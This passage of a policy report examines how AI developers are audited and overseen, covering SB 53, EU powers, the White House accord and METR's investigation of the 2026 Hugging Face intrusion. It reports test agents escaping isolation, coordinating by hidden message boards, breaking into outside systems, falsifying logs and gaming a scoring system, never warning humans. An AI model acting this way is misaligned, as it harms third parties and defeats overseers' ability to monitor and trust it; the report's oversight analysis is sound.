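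The scores are also rough, because Stein and colleagues estimated public attention from the number of Google News results, and uncertainty partly from the number of pages of international standards.

A more serious limitation is that the study records who audits each industry but not how well the arrangement works. Aviation ranks near the top for public involvement, yet the Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of aircraft certification to the manufacturers' own employees. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that this delegation created conflicts of interest. AI oversight that copied aviation's division of work would have the same weakness.

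### Recruitment software and frontier models

Stein and colleagues left out audits of products built on AI models, but their steps fit the screening service fairly well. Biased software can seriously harm applicants, who never agreed to the risk. But the danger is familiar, and comparing how often the software advances applicants from different groups takes few resources. The auditor needs access to personal data but not to weapons secrets. Thousands of employers use such software, far more than one agency could audit, so private firms should do most of the testing.

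A city or national regulator still has to specify how fairness is calculated, so that vendors cannot pick the definition that suits them. It should also assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Whether public bodies should help audit a frontier developer themselves depends on the subject of the audit. Stein and colleagues want them to take part directly when a test concerns critical risks, requires access to a model's inner workings and produces sensitive results. They suggest a joint team of government officials, government-appointed outside experts and senior staff from the developer. The developer's staff would help explain how the model works, but they should not vote on the conclusion.

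| Audit | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in recruitment software | Private auditor that a public body assigns | The same auditor, with public repeats of a sample |
| A developer's governance | Private auditor | Private auditor under public oversight |
| A developer's security | Private auditor, or public staff for the most sensitive systems | The same auditor under public oversight |
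| Standard benchmarks | Private auditor | Private auditor under public oversight |
| Dangerous abilities, with access to the model's inner workings | Public body and experts it appoints, with help from the developer | Public body and its experts |

The events of 2026 seem to weaken the case for leaving governance audits to private firms, which is that other industries already have methods for them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A governance audit should find out whether managers ignore such warnings, but an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to understate the problem. A public body should at least be able to read the auditor's notes and interview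 the same people. Stein and colleagues also recommend giving public bodies access to auditors' information, and cite Enron's auditors as an example of what private firms may withhold.

### How many people a public body needs

Stein and colleagues estimated how many public audit staff would be needed by scaling other regimes to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Matching medical device regulation would take 100–200 people, aviation 600–900, and nuclear cybersecurity 1,250–2,000, although the nuclear figure is scaled up from a staff of only 40. An overseer that mostly checked private auditors, as in accounting, would need fewer than 30.

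They concluded that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of people to test advanced models directly. A simple calculation gives a similar number. They assume that testing for a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. If six developers each needed tests for four threats at the same time, the public body would need up to 6 × 4 × 12, or 288, people. Spreading the tests out so that only a third took place at once would reduce this to 96.

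The staff need not grow at the same rate as the industry, which has grown considerably since 2024. Their work depends more on how many models developers build and how often they change them than on how much money the developers earn.

Finding suitable people may be harder than paying for them. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which examines medical devices, more than 70% of the auditing staff are technical specialists. An AI regulator would need a similar mix of staff and have to compete for them with the companies it tests. Stein and colleagues suggest that the public body keep a list of accredited outside experts it can call on quickly, and pay for the work with both taxes and industry fees. The fees should go into a common fund, so that no tester depends on the goodwill of one developer.

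### California's "trust but verify" law

California has taken on a smaller role. Its SB 53 follows an approach that Bommasani and colleagues call "trust but verify". Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their safety practices but requires them to publish evidence that others can check. Bommasani and colleagues support this approach with case studies of consumer products and energy, in which policy worked better when it combined industry expertise with independent checks on safety claims.

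*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why a state might begin this way. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or allow preventable harm to the public if they wait. A law that produces evidence should help them write a better one later.

Large developers already have to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give the office in writing. These summaries give the state some information about systems that customers never see.

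Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must also give the public a way to report incidents and, from 2027, publish an anonymised annual summary. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can sue them for breaches.

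Verification under SB 53 is much weaker than the name of the approach suggests. The act does not require an outside audit or give the Office of Emergency Services a right to test models. Officials can compare a company's framework with its later reports, but the same company writes both. If the company says it completed a test and nobody inside contradicts it, the state may have no reason to open an investigation. The act's whistleblower protections are therefore an important part of its verification, but they cover few people.

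The definition of an incident also leaves a gap. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer whose model broke into another company's servers without injuring anybody could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

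Ziosi and the other contributors say California still has to ensure sufficient reporting of serious incidents. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect early decisions about implementation to have effects for years, especially decisions about which companies the rules cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

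Detail in the frameworks matters most for enforcement. Nobody can easily show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing", but an official can easily check whether it kept a promise to have two outside teams test, before release, whether each model can help someone make biological weapons. Developers may respond to enforcement by promising less, so the state may need to set a minimum.

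Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the earlier California report, is now at Anthropic. Another member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI. These moves show how few people without industry ties a government can consult, though they don't make the advice wrong.

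### What AI institutes can demand

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. The office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of these models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

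A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. By comparison, SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a developer could treat as a minor business expense.

| Body | What it can demand | What it can only request |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to general-purpose models | Help beyond its legal remit |
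| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing under a law of its own | Access to models, including before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing under a law of its own | Access to models under voluntary agreements |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Nothing under a law of its own | Cooperation with its guidance and research |

The British government set up its institute without statutory powers, so the institute tests models that developers choose to share. The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, also has voluntary agreements with developers, the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Japan's institute concentrates on guidance for evaluating AI systems. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advise the companies involved, but it cannot penalise them for ignoring the advice.

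Voluntary testing lets an institute start work without waiting for legislation. A developer may show an unfinished model to an institute that cannot fine it, and the institute's staff can suggest fixes without opening a formal case. But the developer decides which model to share, when and for how long. Stein and colleagues write that shortages of access, staff and skills have already limited public bodies' work on AI.

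A country could keep an institute for cooperative testing and give a separate regulator the power to compel access. Developers would still have a reason to cooperate with the institute, because the regulator could compel access if they refused. The two bodies would need a written rule about which findings the institute must pass on, because otherwise a developer might offer the institute access in return for keeping findings from the regulator.

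None of these bodies would be the natural place to complain about the screening service. In the EU, national authorities will supervise recruitment software once the AI Act's rules for it apply, and will be able to demand documents, training data and, in some circumstances, source code. In the other three countries, an applicant would have to rely mainly on the agencies and courts that already handle discrimination, data protection and consumer law.

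### Using powers that already exist

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) showed in autumn 2026 that a government can demand answers from AI companies without a new AI law. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry, and it can require companies to hand over documents and testify. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

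Bommasani and colleagues had recommended this kind of approach the year before. They argued that existing authorities could address some of the harms described in incident reports, and that reviewing those authorities would show where the gaps are.

The FTC's powers have fairly clear gaps. Deception is the simpler charge. It fits a company that exaggerates its safeguards, and would also fit a vendor that advertised its screening software as "free of bias" without evidence. But it does not fit a company that openly admits its safeguards are weak. To show that such a company's conduct is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. These conditions are hard to meet for a catastrophe that has never happened. Investigations under these powers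 also tend to begin after something has gone wrong, whereas model tests can take place before release.

### The dispute over compulsion

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 takes the opposite approach from the EU. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. The companies agree to four layers of controls and audits:

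- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

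This is essentially the three-lines model with an outside auditor and a stronger board committee. None of the layers includes a public body. The external auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and the published wording does not require the company to show them to a government or the public. The companies will also meet regularly to update safety standards, so their auditors are likely to judge them against standards the companies wrote themselves.

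President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text does leave room for adding them later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary commitments. Six companies accepted the same four commitments within weeks of the September calls for a slowdown, while federal AI bills were still awaiting a vote on the House floor. Companies can also quickly change a voluntary practice that proves useless. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, also thinks the underlying fears are exaggerated. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." Basu reports that after the signing, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility"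 for safety.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed the accord, but called it only "a start". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace of development. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some.

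AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. But he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

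The best argument for making such rules compulsory is competition. Suppose two developers both believe that a 90-day wait would be wise. If only one waits, the other gains three months, so each has a reason to skip the wait even if both would prefer that everyone waited. A law removes that advantage, at least among the companies it covers. Amodei's essay offers a partial counterargument, a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract the best staff and others copy them. That may work for practices that recruits like and that require little sacrifice, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to give its competitors a three-month advantage.

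Koch and two co-authors also argue that under voluntary self-policing, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". They say that when members of Congress asked OpenAI about other incidents, the company refused to tell them. An official with the power to demand an answer would not have had to accept the refusal.

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to serve itself. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks had already suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which drew attention to the calls for reform, was "orchestrated". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion more mildly, saying the companies may want rules that protect their position and keep out competitors. Amodei had already acknowledged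 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that opened the debate in September, that advocating regulation had brought accusations of capture.

The suspicion is reasonable, because compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit providing moderate assurance costs about $1 million, which is 10% of a $10 million budget but only 0.01% of a $10 billion one. Legislators can largely avoid this problem by applying the rules only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue, as SB 53 does. The wait before using a new model is also poorly suited to protecting a leader, because Anthropic would have to give up some of its own lead if the rule covered the most advanced models first.

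Capture is also a problem for the accord, since the companies write the standards and hire the auditors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to leaving the decision with a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The practical answer is to have public staff who do not work for any developer draft the thresholds and tests. That requires expertise inside government, which voluntary arrangements do little to build.

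The disputed powers also differ in how much damage a mistake could do. A regulator that demands documents it did not need wastes some of a company's staff time, but one that wrongly blocks a model may deprive patients or businesses of months of benefits. A legislature that cannot agree on the power to block releases could still require companies to provide access, report incidents and answer questions truthfully.

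### Why New York City's bias-audit law achieved little

A legal duty may have little effect if the public body does not enforce it. New York City's law on automated hiring tools leaves testing to independent private auditors and enforcement to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. This resembles the division of work the three steps suggest for recruitment software. Employers must publish a summary of the yearly bias audit and tell applicants that they use such a tool. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, so a breach that lasts a year could cost an employer more than $500,000.

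For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tool does so. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have concluded that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

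The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, and ratios below that are the usual warning sign. Perhaps most of the software treated groups similarly, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law did not apply to it and published nothing.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of these might turn out to be compliant on closer legal examination, but the difference is too large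 to explain by a few borderline judgements.

An agency should choose employers at random and ask each one what software it uses, rather than wait for complaints. Applicants are the people most likely to report an employer that ignores its duty to notify them, but without the notice they may not know there is anything to report.

The city could reduce uncertainty about which tools the law covers by requiring larger employers to file a short statement every year. An employer that believed the law did not cover its tool would have to say so and explain how its recruiters reach their decisions. The statement would take perhaps an hour to write, and the department could check the explanation against the vendor's logs. The statements would also show how many employers relied on each reason for not being covered, so the city could tighten the definition if nearly all of them gave the same one.

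### How a Japanese regulator exposed an informant

A public body can fail the people who report to it even more directly. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for General Electric at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, told the Japanese authorities about a cracked steam dryer. He believed that the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was hiding the damage. The industry ministry oversaw nuclear safety until January 2001, when its new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency took over.

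According to *Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant* (The New York Times, 2011), the regulator gave Sugaoka's identity to TEPCO despite a new law shielding whistleblowers. The disclosure effectively shut Sugaoka out of the industry. The regulator told TEPCO to inspect its own reactors rather than sending investigators at once, and the reactors ran for two more years.

In August 2002 the agency announced that it suspected 29 cases of falsified inspection and repair records at TEPCO's plants. The company's president and other senior figures resigned, and by April 2003 TEPCO had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. Sugaoka had therefore reported part of a much larger problem, but the regulator had revealed his identity and let the company investigate itself.

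Japan's nuclear regulator used to belong to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan separated the two roles only in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, when it created a new regulator outside that ministry. Some AI bodies have similarly mixed roles. The EU's AI Office both supports AI development and enforces the rules, and Japan's AI Safety Institute sits within an agency under the industry ministry. An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its models has a further reason to avoid offending that developer, so it is poorly suited to receiving whistleblowers' names, though it can still test models well.

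A separate intake office should receive whistleblowers' reports and record everyone who learns a whistleblower's identity. Staff who deal with the developer every day should get only the facts they need, and they should avoid requests so precise that they reveal the source. If an engineer reports that one safety test never took place, and only ten people know this, investigators can ask the developer for the records of every test it ran that year and check whether that one is missing.

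## Investigating an incident with outsiders: OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

Investigators who ask a developer for a year's test records also need a way to tell whether any are missing. METR, which tests AI models, faced this problem in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is an AI model that does a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Both companies investigated, and OpenAI let METR examine part of the evidence. About five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact.

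### The intrusion and who disclosed it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and used login credentials from there to enter Hugging Face's systems. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The table's entries up to 21 July mostly follow OpenAI's August technical report.

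| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI closes the security holes it knows about and resumes testing |
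| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection; it informs Hugging Face and then the public |
| 29 July–16 August | METR examines evidence at OpenAI's offices during three visits |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |
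| 12 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports "employee-like access" for independent evaluators |
| About 1 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers |
| 8–9 October | The researchers publish a letter, and OpenAI defends the dismissals |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, in a notice on 16 July. It blamed an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

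On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, it had already replaced two and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies established the connection by comparing records. Hugging Face later published a 23-page account to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026), and its chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent.

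OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and Koch and his co-authors criticise it for this. But OpenAI says it had learned of the connection only the day before its disclosure. Its more serious delay came earlier, when it kept testing agents despite signs that they were escaping.

### OpenAI's explanation

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an admission that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A team had noticed the message board in late May, and the responders of 27 June had found one too. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the leaders handling the outage in early July did not know the board existed or understand its significance. They fixed the security holes, and testing resumed. OpenAI concedes that some early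 signals could have led to a faster response, and it is still reviewing why they did not.

The agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. It attributes the behaviour largely to tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task kept trying riskier methods, and messages from other agents led them to stray further from their instructions.

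OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" but also an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. In later tests, it found that the models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when running with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This result is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about research models, which run without those protections.

The word "outlier" also needs qualifying, because the agents' behaviour may not have been unusual even if the damage was. Koch and his co-authors list later reports of OpenAI agents breaking into a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. OpenAI had said in July that nothing else it had found so far was as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

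### What METR could examine

The United States has no public accident investigator for AI, so OpenAI chose who would examine the evidence and agreed the terms with them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out seven questions that the two sides settled on 29 July:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
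- what their written reasoning showed
- whether they hid their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI added the last question, while the others resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. That left out the first message boards in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. OpenAI and METR also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. METR could therefore study how the agents behaved, but it had no mandate to find out why on-call staff had let the test continue on 27 June, and the public has only OpenAI's account of the reasons.

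The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

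OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and then about 200 more. METR checked how complete they were by trying to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR could then trace nearly all of a new sample of 100 messages.

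The additional records changed the findings. METR did not discover until its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the logs of their own actions. If its access had ended after the two planned days, METR would have missed this and worked from less than half of the evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, but it could easily have declined.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of METR's mandate and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cases METR marked in the text.

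METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that refuses a fee is still not fully independent if it needs the company's goodwill for access.

### What METR found

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% soon joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

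The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR searched for cases in which an agent tried to warn a human and found none, though in three to six cases an agent briefly considered it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications METR found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning indicated that these were meant to fool the automatic scoring system, not people.

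METR and OpenAI gave different accounts of the motive. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) said all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. METR found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. They expected the scoring system to check their method as well, so they mainly searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no check on method. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's August account also discusses the agents' reasoning about the scoring system.

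METR's greatest difficulty was the volume of evidence. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they were lying but was not confident it would have noticed. A future investigator could have a different developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts. If that model were openly downloadable, it could run on the company's computers, so no confidential data would have to leave the company.

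### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke its rules on confidential information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports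 that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they maintain that they acted within the scope of their jobs. Korbak had to work closely with outsiders while policies for the unprecedented investigation "were being developed in real time", and the letter says he tried to follow them as they were at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on an agreement to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that board members and executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

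Wang's case is different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's new models to a news site.

Korbak also says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. If both are right, contact with outsiders was at least part of the reason, but only Korbak and Balesni have described those conversations publicly.

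Both sides could be partly right about the rules, because a company can have a clear general policy on secrets and still leave staff unsure what an invited investigator may see. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, which rule prohibited this or whether a manager had approved it. It is also unclear whether other employees did the same and kept their jobs. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons to withhold these details, but its remaining staff need the details to know what conduct to avoid.

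The effect on those staff matters even if every dismissal was justified. People may stay silent because of what they think OpenAI might do, as with the exit agreements it abandoned in 2024. The researchers write that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help careful employees and help the company enforce its rules fairly.

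### OpenAI's new agreements with outside assessors

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but that did not happen. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the others.

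| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is provisionally agreed |
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
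| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The research model was never going to be released, so a test before release would not have taken place. The paper's call for embedded evaluators goes further in one respect than the August investigation, in which METR could not examine how the agents' behaviour arose in training.

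The access still seems well short of an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's September pledge. Anthropic's arrangement appears closer to the idea. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would get employee-level access there.

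Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It may publish something an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This protects OpenAI against rumours while letting readers know that something is missing.

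The rules for conversations are a greater problem. NPR reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But the company would still know about the conversation before an unlisted employee could discuss a complaint about management. The assessors are therefore not a safe place to report wrongdoing, and OpenAI's staff still need someone else outside the company to report it to.

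### The Medicare breach and a duty to notify

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, at least two months later, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

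Ordinary data-breach laws handle such cases poorly. EU law, for example, normally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach of personal data under its control. That puts the duty on the victim, which may not know that anyone has broken in. When an AI agent is the intruder, its developer may hold the best evidence, a log of everything the agent did. The developer should therefore have to notify the victim and a public authority within 72 hours of learning that its system entered another organisation's systems without permission.

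In the Medicare case, such a duty would have cut the delay to three days after OpenAI knew. It would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. To help there, the duty would also have to cover escapes from a test environment in which no outsider is known to have been harmed. OpenAI's responders traced the agents' activity to the hacking test on 27 June. A report within 72 hours would have reached the authority by 30 June, eleven days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Under a 15-day limit, as in California's law, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, the day after agents first ran code there.

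An official who received a report could have asked whether the test was still running and who had approved that. The report alone would not have stopped the agents, but those questions might have reached senior managers. OpenAI could report quickly when it was clear whom to tell. On 6 July, a day after investigating the outage, it privately told the maker of the affected software about a security flaw.

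Developers could reasonably object that agents often break small rules and that an authority would receive more reports than it could handle. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A notification law could make a similar distinction, requiring a regular summary of minor incidents and a report within 72 hours when an agent gets out of its test environment or into someone else's systems. Early reports should be confidential so that attackers don't learn about a security hole before it is fixed.

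### A mandate the company cannot end

Aviation has a well-established procedure for investigating accidents. Under the international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads investigations independently of the FAA. An airline must report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The board can compel people to provide evidence. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to supply technical experts, but not lawyers or insurers, and it determines the probable cause itself.

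Under this model, the law would require an AI investigation. The investigator would decide which dates and documents were relevant, and could look into management decisions as well as the agents' behaviour. The developer's engineers would help interpret the evidence, as OpenAI's did for METR. The developer could ask the investigator to remove trade secrets from the report, but the investigator would make the final decision.

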